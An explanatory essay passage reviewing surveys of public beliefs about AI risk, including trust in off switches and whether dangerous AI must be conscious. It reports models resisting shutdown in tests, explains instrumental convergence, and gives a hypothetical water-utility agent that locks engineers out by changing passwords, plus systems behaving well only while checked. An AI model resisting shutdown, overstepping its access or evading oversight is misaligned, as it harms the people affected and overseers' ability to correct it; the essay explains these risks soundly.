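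Animal metaphors are among the rarer ones, at 2%, though they come closest to describing training with rewards. One participant described teaching a dog tricks by rewarding it for doing good things. People who have given a dog a biscuit each time it comes indoors, and then seen it go out more often so that it can come back in, already have a fair idea of how a reward can teach the wrong aim.

Cheng and colleagues also wanted to know whether people were coming to see AI as more human. They had a language model read each metaphor with the word "AI" blanked out and estimate how likely various pronouns were to fill the gap:

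```
score = log( [P(he) + P(she)] / P(it) )
```

"He is a teacher" is a more likely sentence than "It is a teacher", so comparing AI to a teacher scores above zero, which counts as human-like. For warmth and competence, the software measured how close each metaphor was to words people associate with those qualities and how far it was from their opposites.

Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. Comparisons with teachers, friends and assistants became more common, and those with computers, search engines and mirrors became less common. The scoring is crude for any single answer. For example, it rated "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" as warm. Averaging over about a thousand people a month should smooth out some of these errors. The data stop in August 2024, so they don't cover how people have seen AI agents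 since then.

People's metaphors for AI differed by gender, race and age, sometimes in ways the researchers did not expect. Women and non-binary people gave more human-like metaphors than men, but ones that implied less warmth and competence, and they mentioned robots and genies more often. Men more often chose teachers, search engines and computers. Participants who were not white described AI as warmer, more competent and more human-like, and mentioned genies and gods more often, while white participants more often chose search engines. People over about 38 were more likely to call AI a friend. Older and non-white participants also trusted AI more, and women trusted it less.

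People's metaphors for AI modestly predicted how much they trusted it. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how much people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 groups of metaphors explained another 3 percentage points, and adding the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness explained another 6, for a total of 21%. People whose metaphors were warm and competent tended to trust AI more, as did those who compared it to a brain or a god, while those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less. Each participant answered only once, so friendly metaphors may increase trust, or people who already trust AI may choose friendlier metaphors.

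Cheng and colleagues suggest that "tool" may be a more accurate way to think of AI than "genie" or "god". That is sensible advice for someone inclined to believe whatever a chatbot writes, but it would be a poor guide to an AI agent that carries out a long task and has access to passwords.

### What people expect to go wrong

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, tested expectations more directly. In August 2025 they gave 960 Americans one scenario each about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. The 24 scenarios covered 12 kinds of failure, with two for each. Many were adapted from reported incidents, and eight specialists checked that each one illustrated the intended failure. Some participants read only the set-up and described what could go wrong. The rest also read what went wrong and rated how likely something similar was in real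 life.

In one scenario, a person asks Waso about their legal rights over a property line. Waso cites a local law that entitles them to move their fence by two feet, but no such law exists. People with different pictures of a chatbot would probably account for this differently:

| Picture | Likely explanation of the invented law | Likely next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Database | The records contain a mistake | Report the wrong entry |
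| Script | An employee wrote a false answer | Blame the company |
| Tool | I asked the question badly | Ask it again, more carefully |
| Mind | It misunderstood me, or it lied | Ask it whether it is sure |
| Word prediction | Real laws sound like this one | Look the law up elsewhere |

These are deductions from the pictures, not survey results, and people mix the pictures. For example, one of Cheng's participants wrote that AI was like "if google pretended to be a human".

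When asked what could go wrong, Li's participants mostly named failures users can see on the screen. Poor or unsatisfactory output appeared in 27.8% of the answers and invented information in 26.7%. Some drew practical conclusions, including one who had asked AI for recipes before but would not do so for a friend with a nut allergy, because a mistake could be fatal. Others expected very little to go wrong, including one who felt that AI is "non biased and fact based".

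People rarely mentioned failures that begin before the chatbot reaches them, such as developers collecting data without permission or failing to explain what a system can't do. They also rarely mentioned malicious use, but this may be partly because the researchers' scenarios mostly asked participants to imagine themselves as the user, and few people imagine themselves doing harm. Some participants knew about misuse but had not thought of it while picturing their own use, such as for a trivia night. When asked later in the same survey who should deal with AI's harms, they called for laws to stop people using it to steal and scam.

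The harms people foresaw depended more on the setting than on the type of failure. In two scenarios, the chatbot Waso showed the same lapse of common sense. It denied that any African country begins with K in one, and put a cereal containing nuts into a nut-free recipe in the other. Participants worried about false beliefs in the first scenario and bodily injury in the second, and within each setting they named much the same harms whether or not they had read about the failure. Evidently they could foresee that a recipe might injure someone with an allergy without any idea of why a chatbot would make the mistake. Such everyday knowledge helps much less with an AI agent running a company's computers, because few people know what an accident there would look like.

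Participants tended to rate failures as most likely when they came from the way people use AI. Everyone who read about students handing in essays written by Waso, against their instructor's rules, rated this very likely, while only one person gave that rating to Waso summarising an article as gibberish. Each of these results comes from only about 20 people, because the 960 participants were split across 48 versions of the survey. The sample was also unusually familiar with the technology, since 93% had used at least one generative AI tool.

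None of the 12 failures involves a system pursuing an aim its makers did not intend, so the study can't show whether people would recognise that kind of failure. When asked who should address the potential harms, 48.9% of participants named governments and regulators, 46.7% AI companies, 11.6% users and 7.1% the general public, and 29.5% thought that several of these should share the work. Many participants, including one who explained that "They built it," considered the companies both the most responsible and the best placed to act.

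## The belief that programmers are in control and can switch it off

The participant who said "They built it" was explaining why AI companies should deal with AI's harms. Other people take the same fact as a reason not to worry, because they assume that whoever built a machine can control it or turn it off. In 2023, a Rethink Priorities study collected examples of this reasoning, including the comment "It will only do as programed".

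### Why people rejected the warning

In May 2023 many prominent AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a first survey, Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The researchers then asked a new sample of 1,101 American adults, recruited through Prolific, whether they agreed and to explain briefly why.

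About 31% of the new sample disagreed, which left 342 people whose comments the researchers analysed. Lance Bush sorted the comments into themes, and David Moss reviewed his work and coded the comments again. A comment could count towards several themes. Bush and Moss coded only what people wrote, not what it might imply, so "AI is nothing to worry about" did not count as a claim that AI won't cause extinction.

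| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | "It's not nuclear war bad" |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown" |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | "It is unlikely to happen anytime soon" |
| People will control AI | 8.8% | "AI will always rely on humans" |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | "I think AI technology should be embraced" |
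| AI is not capable of it, often because it is not conscious | 5% | "I don't think that AI can have consciousness" |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | "I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | It could not cause extinction "without a physical body" |

These are percentages of the people who disagreed with the statement. About 30 people mentioned control, which is under 3% of everyone who took the survey. Moss corrected a reader who thought that only 23% of people disbelieved in extinction from AI, explaining that people can doubt it without giving that as their reason for disagreeing, or even while agreeing with the statement. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey that asked directly for the probability of extinction from AI, 13% of people answered zero, about 30% answered somewhere between zero and 4%, and the median answer was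 15%.

The statement probably produced many of the comments about other priorities, because it led people to compare AI with nuclear war and pandemics. Someone who thinks nuclear war is worse may still want governments to act on AI. Younger people made this objection more often (43.3%, compared with 27.8% of older people), though "older" here means over about 30, the median age of those who disagreed. Many commenters named climate change, which the statement doesn't mention.

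In the comments that AI is not a threat yet, Moss noticed that many people treated its present weakness as reason enough not to worry now. That follows only if AI will stay weak for a long time or if people will be able to deal with it once it becomes strong. The second assumption is a belief about control, so the 8.8% may understate how many people relied on one. The first assumption now looks wrong. One commenter described AI in 2023 as "just taking information and rewriting it". *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101* describes an even older quiz from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which marked 79% of Americans wrong for believing that AI could write basic software by itself, something it now does routinely.

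People may also not give their real reasons. Moss warns that someone may dislike the statement first and find an objection afterwards. If so, answering the objection would not change their mind. The comments are better evidence of which arguments people find natural than of what would persuade them.

The control theme covers several ideas. Some people thought AI would be safe "as long as" somebody regulated it or handled it correctly from the start, a condition that people might fail to meet. Others thought control was guaranteed and gave three reasons: AI does only what people program it to do, companies already control what it produces, and people can shut a dangerous machine off.

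### "It will only do as programed"

Other commenters called AI "still a programmable machine" and expected that programming it to act responsibly would be easy. People who are familiar with technology can also hold this belief. A writer for the technology website Android Central, discussing a poll about AI destroying humanity, insisted that "It's all code" and that only the programmers do any thinking or learning. Yet the same writer thought that AI could lead humanity to extinction, so the belief does not always reassure people.

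Many people agree that AI only follows human instructions when a survey suggests it. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,519 American adults in October 2025 whether generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". About 42% agreed at least somewhat (only 7% strongly), 33% disagreed, and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. The 42% agreed even though the researchers had earlier given everyone a definition of AI which mentioned that some systems work without human supervision.

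The statement that AI does only what people tell it to do can mean two things. It may mean that a chatbot sits idle until someone types a question, which was broadly true of most chatbots in 2025, or that everything the chatbot then does comes from somebody's instructions. Few people seem to hold the second view strictly. Just 15% agreed that AI makes things up only when someone uses it in a bad way, and 18% that AI always tells the truth if the prompt is well written. About 70% expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended consequences. Since 42% agreed that AI does only what people tell it to do, at least a tenth of the sample must have agreed with that and also expected unintended harm.

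Those people are not contradicting themselves, because a program with a bug does exactly what its programmers told it to do, which is why they have to fix it. The belief that AI does only what it is programmed to do can therefore be literally true, and AI can still be dangerous if programmers don't foresee what their instructions will lead to.

The belief is right in an important way, because whenever a chatbot does harm, people made decisions that led to it, and it makes sense to hold them responsible.

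But the belief is a poor guide to what the system will do, because its behavior depends on the weights it learned in training. The same code can run a network that has learned to keep its promises and one that has learned to break them.

More recent polls suggest that many Americans don't hold this belief strictly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September 2026 that most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. That same month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, added that people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others, a fear that fits the belief that AI does what people tell it to. Worry also doesn't show how likely people think an outcome is, as Moss pointed out about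 earlier polls.

### "Companies clearly can control exactly what it does"

One commenter argued that companies must be in control because most of them had managed to filter out illegal and sexual content. Anyone can check that popular chatbots usually refuse requests for forbidden material. The internet contains plenty of such material, so a network trained only to continue text would often have supplied it. Companies have evidently changed how their systems behave, even in products that huge numbers of people try to misuse.

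Still, a chatbot's need for a filter counts against the commenter's conclusion. A payroll program doesn't need a filter for swearing, because nobody wrote swearing into it. Developers filter a chatbot because its network can produce things they don't want. They train it to refuse, and they add separate software that blocks any questions or answers it recognises as forbidden.

Filtering works best when developers know in advance what they want to block and can recognise it from the text. An AI agent's actions can be harder to judge. For example, an agent might copy a file, open a network connection and create a user account. Technicians do these things every day, and whether they amount to a repair or a break-in depends on the agent's goal. A filter that checks each step separately could approve every step of a break-in.

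How reliable a filter must be also depends on the harm. A filter that blocks 999 of every 1,000 unwanted outputs would let 1,000 through over a million attempts. A company can survive 1,000 obscene replies, but even one output that helps to cause an irreversible disaster is unacceptable. The commenter's evidence shows that companies can make a kind of output rare, which is far from enough to justify the word "exactly".

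Filtering also depends on what companies choose to block, and many people doubt their motives. Only 29% of Eom and colleagues' respondents agreed that generative AI systems are designed to operate in the public's best interest. Half of the American adults in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) expected companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards. The pollsters defined expert-level AI as systems that pursue complex goals independently and match skilled professionals at a wide range of tasks. Neither survey covered whether companies *could* control their systems if they tried, so it is unclear how many people share the commenter's confidence.

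### "Cannot just be shut off"

Another commenter, who admitted to not fully understanding AI, couldn't see "why the computer running the supposed dangerous AI cannot just be shut off". The question is reasonable, since every AI system needs chips and electricity, and the largest ones run in data centres that have owners, addresses and power cables. This belief also doesn't depend on the other two, because someone could accept that nobody wrote the system's aims and that no filter catches everything, and still think that shutting off the computer would end the danger.

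An off switch can take forms other than a literal plug. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes three places where people could intervene. At a data centre, they can cut the power, the network or physical access. At the model, they can withdraw customers' access or restrict what it can do. They can also control who gets the specialised chips that the most advanced systems need.

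For an off switch to stop a dangerous system, though, four things have to be true:

1. Someone notices the danger in time.
2. That person has the authority and the will to act.
3. They can reach every copy of the system.
4. The people who rely on the system can bear to lose it.

A supermarket chain might have an AI agent that orders stock, books lorries and pays suppliers. If the agent started paying a supplier that doesn't exist, the payments would look like thousands of others, and it could make them faster than an accountant could check them. The money might be gone before anyone noticed. People who think of AI as a database or a script might be especially slow to notice, because they would be looking for a wrong record or a careless employee.

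Now suppose that the night manager does spot an odd payment. She may not have permission to stop the system that supplies every shop in the chain. If she does, she still has to decide whether a suspicion justifies it, since most odd payments are innocent. On a simple view, she should shut the system down when the loss she expects to prevent is greater than the cost of stopping:

```
p × L > C

p = the chance that something is seriously wrong
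L = the loss that a shutdown would prevent
C = the cost of the shutdown
```

If shutting down an AI agent costs £2 million and would prevent a loss of £40 million, a programmer should do it once she thinks the chance of serious trouble is above 5%. At 3%, she should leave the agent running, even though serious trouble will sometimes follow. She may wait until the chance is well above 5% if her employer punishes false alarms more than missed problems.

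The formula also shows why reliance on the system matters. Suppose the chain has since dismissed the staff who knew how to order stock by hand, so a shutdown now means empty shelves and costs £20 million, ten times as much as before. The manager should then wait until she thinks serious trouble is as likely as not, even though the switch still works perfectly. The choice would be harder for a hospital or a power grid that depended on AI, because people could die if the system were switched off.

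A trained network is a file, and anyone with that file and suitable chips can run it. The developer can stop the copies on its own servers, but not a stolen copy or one that a user downloaded after the developer published the weights. Switching off a system also doesn't undo what it has already done, such as passing a password to someone else.

All four conditions can fail even if the system does nothing to protect itself. The AI Policy Institute notes that, in controlled tests, some advanced models have also resisted attempts to limit them or shut them down.

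An off switch is still a good remedy for an ordinary malfunction, when the fault is obvious, the system runs in one place and its owner has a backup. People can also prepare for worse cases by monitoring their systems, deciding beforehand who may stop them, keeping track of copies and making sure that somebody can still do the work by hand. So it is fair to believe that people can switch off a dangerous AI system if they have prepared to do so, but those who think they can "just" switch it off are wrong to assume that no preparation is necessary.

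### What polls ask about switching AI off

No published poll seems to have directly measured whether the public believes people could switch off a dangerous AI system, though several have measured whether the public wants that ability. In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll of 1,007 likely American voters, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Someone could agree with both statements whether they assume AI already has an off switch or fear that nobody will ever build one.

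The closest thing to a question about shutdown comes from the Bryson Gillette survey of 2,000 American adults, published in autumn 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The pollsters listed several abilities and asked when AI would have each of them, from "already can" to "never". Fewer than half of the respondents said AI can already take action to avoid being shut down, which the pollsters counted as an ability it already had.

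The rest don't necessarily trust the off switch. Someone who answered "within 2-3 years" got the question wrong but expects trouble soon, and someone who answered "not sure" may have no view. Those who got it right may still trust the switch, because a system can try to avoid a shutdown and fail.

The survey also found that people who scored higher on the whole list were more worried about control. Among high scorers, 77% thought the risk of AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 52% of low scorers. But the list included AI's ability to deceive people and to act against a shutdown, so anyone who already saw AI as hard to control was likely to score higher. The gap therefore doesn't show that knowledge makes people more cautious.

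A better poll would describe a situation, such as a company discovering that its AI agent is stealing money, and ask whether the company could stop the agent. It could then ask respondents to say in their own words what might get in the way, to see which of the four conditions they think of unprompted.

### Experts who trust the off switch

About a third of the experts whom Severin Field surveyed agreed that people can always turn off AI that behaves badly, so the belief can't be due only to ignorance of how AI works. Agreement was 15% among experts who knew at least a fair amount about scalable oversight and 41% among the others. Scalable oversight means methods for evaluating and controlling AI systems that are more capable than the people overseeing them.

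The gap is large but based on few people. Only 23% of the sample, or about 26 people, knew the concept that well, so the 15% represents roughly four. The AI safety researchers in the sample, who strongly rejected the statement, probably also knew the term, so part of the gap may be a difference between professions. Most of these researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship that also supported the survey.

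One argument safety researchers give for doubting the off switch is called instrumental convergence. A system will usually fail to achieve its aim if somebody turns it off first, so a capable system with almost any aim would have a reason to avoid being turned off, even if nobody had given it a survival instinct. In Field's survey, 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Yet 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, and many had therefore reached a similar conclusion without knowing the argument.

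Experts' goals for AI may also affect how far they trust the off switch. On Field's five-point agreement scale, experts who wanted to soon build AI that outperforms the best human scientists gave the off-switch statement an average of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted to build it. People who trust the switch have less reason to delay, but eagerness for the technology also gives people a motive to trust the switch.

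Field tried to change the experts' minds by giving each a randomly chosen short passage to read. One, by the leading AI researcher Stuart Russell, summarised the fear that AI systems will pursue the wrong aims. Another, used as a comparison, was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. The experts' views shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to show that the passages had any effect. The experts also disagreed about what people most often get wrong about catastrophic risk. One named the belief that people can turn off AI systems that behave badly, and another named the belief that AI will eventually behave in a way that destroys humans.

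## Whether people think a dangerous AI must be conscious or malicious

Some people trust neither programmers nor off switches but still see no danger, because they think a machine can't want to hurt anyone. A few of those who rejected the CAIS statement said that AI can't cause extinction, often because it isn't conscious. This reasoning holds only if an AI must be conscious to be dangerous. Many people who fear AI may believe the same thing and expect AI to become conscious.

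### Four things that come apart

Intelligence is the ability to solve problems, and autonomy is the capacity to set goals and act without being told to. Consciousness is the capacity to have experiences, and ill will is the wish to see someone harmed. A person or machine can have some of these traits without the others. A chess program plays brilliantly but does nothing until someone starts a game. A robot vacuum cleaner has a weak kind of autonomy, since it starts cleaning by itself, but it presumably feels nothing. A newborn baby feels hunger but can't make a plan to relieve it, and a man can hate his neighbour for thirty years without harming him.

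Adult humans have the first three together, and sometimes the fourth, so people get little practice telling them apart. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) cites the neuroscientist Anil Seth's warning against linking consciousness too quickly with intelligence or language just because they go together in humans. Academic writing can blur the terms too. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) calls the lines between superintelligence and artificial consciousness "fluid" and connects both with fears of AI that is malevolent or misaligned with humans. Unlike a malevolent system, which wants people to suffer, a misaligned one may have no interest in them at all.

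*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports pilot studies that asked Americans what "autonomy" and "sentience" mean. Their ideas of autonomy, such as independence, self-control and making one's own choices, were close to scholarly ones. Their idea of sentience centred on pain, pleasure and moods, but it also included free will, self-awareness, humanlike intelligence and being alive. So someone who says that only a sentient AI would be dangerous may be thinking mostly of free will, and it is sensible to worry about a machine that can refuse orders.

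### The Corion experiments

The main experiments, with 2,702 people in all, were meant to separate autonomy from sentience. They were about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, looks things up and writes summaries.

In the first experiment, 254 people read one of two descriptions of Corion. In one, Corion acted independently of others and could turn itself on at any time. When a cool breeze came into the room, it turned itself on, set aside its maths and decided to read about wind and heat instead. In the other, Corion stayed off until somebody needed a calculation. In the second experiment, 256 other people read about a Corion that either had feelings or had none. The same breeze gave the Corion with feelings intense pleasure and left it content for a long time, while the one without feelings felt nothing.

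Everyone then read about an afternoon when a boss blamed Corion for a mistake and made it work overtime. Participants rated how much mind, autonomy and sentience Corion had. They also rated, from 1 to 7, their agreement with statements about AI in general, such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people."

The third and fourth experiments varied autonomy and sentience at once, so there were four versions of Corion: autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The fourth experiment also left the words "autonomy" and "sentience" out of the descriptions, in case participants already understood them differently.

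| Experiment | People | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm from AI | Effect of sentience on perceived harm from AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: autonomy varied | 254 | Raised it (d = 0.28) | Not tested |
| 2: sentience varied | 256 | Not tested | Raised it (d = 0.32) |
| 3: both varied | 741 | Raised it (partial eta squared = .01) | No detectable effect |
| 4: both varied, labels removed | 1,451 | Raised it (partial eta squared = .003) | No detectable effect |

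The two measures of size work like this:

```
d = (average in one group - average in the other) / standard deviation

partial eta squared = variation due to the description
                      / (that variation + unexplained variation)
```

A d of 0.28 is small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who read about the autonomous Corion would see more harm in AI than a random person from the other group about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. A partial eta squared of .003 means the description accounted for 0.3% of the variation. That corresponds to a d of roughly 0.11, which would lower the 58% to about 53%.

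Participants had taken in the description, which raised their ratings of Corion's autonomy from 12 to 75 out of 100 in the first experiment. But a single fictional assistant, described as liking to read about the wind, gives people little reason to change their minds about AI as a whole, so a small effect is unsurprising.

Sentience raised perceived harm only when it was described alone. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that this is because people infer autonomy from sentience. In the second experiment, participants rated the Corion with feelings about 37 points higher on autonomy than the one without, although the descriptions dealt only with sensing and feeling. They may have been reacting to autonomy they had inferred. The descriptions in the later experiments stated whether Corion was autonomous, which left less to infer. An exploratory analysis of the fourth experiment also fits this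 explanation.

It is plausible that autonomy matters more than sentience, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. People also inferred sentience from autonomy, rating the autonomous Corion in the first experiment about 30 points higher on sentience. That experiment therefore can't show whether autonomy or assumed feelings caused the result, and only the last two can. In the fourth, autonomy had an effect of about d = 0.11 and sentience about 0.06 in one direction or the other, each with a margin of error of about 0.10. Only the effect of autonomy was statistically significant, but the two are too close to establish that autonomy matters more. The third experiment separates them better. The researchers also mention that it took place after ChatGPT had changed the news about AI, which might partly explain why its results differ from the second's.

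The results may also depend on the stories used. In them, the sentient Corion enjoyed a breeze. A Corion that raged at its boss or dreaded being switched off would have been equally sentient, but might have frightened people much more. None of the four versions wished anybody harm, so the experiments did not test the effect of ill will.

The experiments also did not test beliefs about catastrophe, since someone who agrees that AI may harm future generations could be thinking of unemployment. Autonomy also had no detectable effect on support for banning advanced kinds of AI. Sentience raised that support in the second experiment, lowered it in the third, and neither raised nor lowered it in the fourth.

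Sentience had a larger average effect than autonomy across all seven outcomes (d = 0.90 versus 0.70). That average mostly reflects how much mind people saw in Corion, so it doesn't show that sentience is what scares people.

### Fear grew faster than belief in sentient AI

The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation where several of the Corion researchers work, has tracked related beliefs since 2021 in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. In the first wave, 51% of Americans thought AI might harm them personally, 69% thought it might harm people in the United States, and 65% thought it might harm future generations. By 2023, people felt more threatened by AI and attributed more mind to it than in 2021, and 48% agreed that it was likely to cause human extinction.

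Belief that sentient AI already exists barely changed over the same two years and stood at about 20% in 2023, according to *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023). *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that in late 2024, 17% said sentient AI already existed, 45% said it did not, and 38% were not sure.

So a growing belief that today's machines have feelings can't explain the growth in fear between 2021 and 2023, but expectations about future machines still could. The public generally expects sentient AI within two to five years, and support for banning its development rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. The rise in support is ambiguous, though, because people might want a ban to protect humans from the machines or to spare the machines from suffering.

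More recent figures can't be used to extend the trend. In the October 2025 survey that asked whether generative AI can do only what humans tell it to, 48.6% of Americans considered AI very or extremely risky for society and 24.1% for themselves (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *AI Topline 1*, 2026). These risk questions differ too much from the AIMS ones to compare the results. The Sentience Institute ran another wave in 2025 (Pauketat, *2025 End of Year Summary*, 2026), but its results do not seem to be out yet.

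In its 2024 wave, the institute put the same questions to 1,099 people from nationally representative panels and 1,510 from Prolific, which had also supplied the participants for the Corion experiments. The Prolific sample knew more about AI, saw it as less of a threat (4.47 versus 4.72 on the seven-point scale) and was less likely to believe that sentient AI exists (11% versus 17%). Comparisons between versions of Corion are still fair because participants were randomly assigned, but the general public might react more or less strongly to the same descriptions.

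### Which kinds of mind go together

A one-off supplement to the survey in 2023 gives a better view of how people divide up a machine's mind. It asked 1,099 Americans how far large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have each of 14 capacities. The researchers then used factor analysis, a technique that finds which answers tend to rise and fall together. They found three groups:

| Group | Capacities that belonged to it most clearly |
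| --- | --- |
| Thinking and getting on with people | Being rational, thinking analytically, being friendly with humans, keeping goals that are safe for humans |
| Self-direction | Seeking power, having its own motivations, deciding its own goals |
| Feeling | Having feelings, experiencing emotions |

Self-awareness fell between the first two groups. Otherwise, people seem to distinguish between a machine having its own goals and a machine having feelings, at least when a questionnaire lists the two side by side. That is encouraging for anyone trying to explain misalignment, which requires goals but not feelings.

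People who rated the models as rational also tended to rate them as friendly and safe, as if a rational system would also have good intentions. This is worrying because a system can be very good at working out how to reach any goal, including a harmful one.

This also helps to explain the odd finding that people who saw more mind in language models tended to feel less threatened by AI. The "mind" score averaged all 14 ratings, including friendliness, upholding human values and having safe goals. Anyone who thinks chatbots are friendly and safe will therefore score high on mind and low on threat, whether or not they think chatbots have feelings. So the finding doesn't show that people are reassured by seeing AI as conscious.

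### Would experience make AI more dangerous?

The nearest thing to a direct question comes from a survey in May 2024. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, questioned 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. By subjective experience they meant perceiving and feeling things from a viewpoint of one's own, which covers both consciousness and sentience. The two groups gave quite similar forecasts of when AI would have it:

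| Median estimate of the chance that AI with subjective experience... | Public | AI researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| already existed in 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| will exist by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| will exist by 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| will never exist | 25% | 10% |

Individuals disagreed widely. A quarter of the public put the chance of "never" at 70% or more, and another quarter at 3% or less. Only about 6% of invited researchers took part, so the right-hand column may not represent the field.

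Among the public, 59% agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and 14% disagreed. Among the researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. Those who agreed may still think that an AI without subjective experience could be dangerous, so these results don't show whether people consider consciousness necessary for danger. In the same survey, 38% of the public thought that subjective experience would enable AI to behave more morally towards humanity, and 24% disagreed, so some people probably expect it to increase both the danger and the chance of moral behaviour.

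Dreksler and colleagues also asked which tasks an AI would need subjective experience to do as well as a skilled human. The answers are relevant here because a dangerous AI might do some of these tasks.

| Task | Public who said it requires subjective experience | AI researchers who said so |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serve as a therapist | 68% | 43% |
| Act as a fair judge | 61% | 33% |
| Run a political campaign | 33% | 20% |
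| Develop a scientific theory | 31% | 25% |
| Chat convincingly online | 31% | 21% |
| Accumulate vast wealth | 20% | 10% |

Most of the public accepts that a machine with no inner life could get rich, run a campaign and pass for a person online. People who accept this probably also accept that such a machine could do serious harm, though some may not. The 20% to 33% who think these tasks require conscious experience may find it hard to imagine an unconscious AI gathering money and influence.

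No published study seems to test directly whether people think an AI must be conscious, or must mean harm, to be dangerous. The task ratings and the Corion results both suggest that most people don't treat consciousness as a strict requirement, even if they find a conscious machine scarier. This is an inference from questions about other things, and interviews in which people explained their answers could overturn it.

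There is even less evidence on whether people think a dangerous AI must be malicious. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) had 975 Americans rate a selection of 26 entities, from a rock to an adult human. Participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock, yet they gave a Tesla with self-driving software about as much moral responsibility for harm as they gave a chimpanzee. People can evidently blame a machine without believing that it feels much. But people also blame careless drivers who mean no harm, so the ratings don't show whether any participants thought the car was malicious.

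Quinnipiac's pollsters found that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others. This would fit equally well with a belief that harm requires someone malicious and with ordinary experience of crime.

### How an indifferent system does harm

Suppose that a water company puts an AI agent in charge of its valves during a drought and scores it by how full the reservoir is. The agent predicts the result of each available action and takes the one with the highest score. The numbers here are invented:

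| Action | Predicted reservoir level | Households without water |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the valves open | 40% | 0 |
| Close the main to the town | 70% | 20,000 |
| Close the main and change the engineers' passwords | 85% | 20,000 |

The agent chooses the third option because engineers who could log in would reopen the main. The right-hand column doesn't affect the choice because the company left it out of the score. To choose this way, the agent needs only a way to predict results, a score to compare them by, and access to the valves and passwords. It doesn't have to hate the townspeople or enjoy a full reservoir.

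If the company deducted one point for every 100 households without water, closing the main would lose the agent 200 points, so it would leave the valves open without having become any kinder. Looking for ill will in such a system is also a poor way to detect the danger, because you would find none in the version that cuts off the town.

A real water company would probably spot this fault within hours. The problem is harder with a system that can tell when people are checking it and behave well until they stop. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that this ability, which researchers call situational awareness, requires no assumptions about experience. Researchers can test whether a model recognises an evaluation and changes its behaviour, and the answer matters for safety whether or not the model feels anything.

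### The case that consciousness matters

Safety researchers can define an agent's aims through its behaviour alone, which avoids the dispute over whether the agent at the reservoir really wants anything. A thirsty person wants water partly because thirst is unpleasant, and on one philosophical view a thing that feels nothing can't have wants, only states that people find it convenient to call wants. That may well be right about the word, but the town's taps are dry whether or not the agent has wants in this sense.

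A more practical objection is that a machine without feelings, which help people and other animals set priorities, may be unable to pursue an open-ended aim for years against clever opponents. If so, the 59% who consider AI with experience more dangerous would be right. Nobody can rule this out, but AI agents already carry out long tasks and get round obstacles. Either they do this without consciousness, which means that much ability doesn't require it, or they are already conscious, and we can't rely on its absence to protect us. The objection is therefore reassuring only about abilities that AI hasn't yet shown.

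*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) proposes building AI that is provably not conscious, partly to reduce existential risk. It draws on the idea of a utility monster, a being that gets so much more out of life than anyone else that a strict utilitarian would have to give it everything. An AI that saw itself this way might conclude that killing all humans was morally right. It might reach this conclusion without malice, because it had been successfully aligned with a moral theory that people taught it. The paper presents its proposal as a partial solution, since problems of alignment and misuse would remain.

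In that scenario, however, the harm comes from the AI, or the company that runs it, believing that the AI is conscious. A system could act on that belief even if it were false. The proposal's main contribution may be to show why a justified belief that a system is not conscious would be worth having, even for people who think consciousness itself is irrelevant.

People's own beliefs could matter in the same way. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) argues that whether AI seems conscious will have large consequences for society, whatever the scientific answer turns out to be, and that public views are still fluid but may soon harden. One possible consequence is that people become reluctant to switch an AI off. Describing Corion as sentient generally made people more inclined to think that AI deserves fair and respectful treatment. In the 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 33% of the public agreed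 that an AI with subjective experience should be free to act without others' control, and 49% agreed that it should have "computing rights", which included access to energy. A night manager who held that view would have to overcome a moral objection, as well as her doubts about the evidence, before she cut the power.

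## How people imagine AI causing a catastrophe

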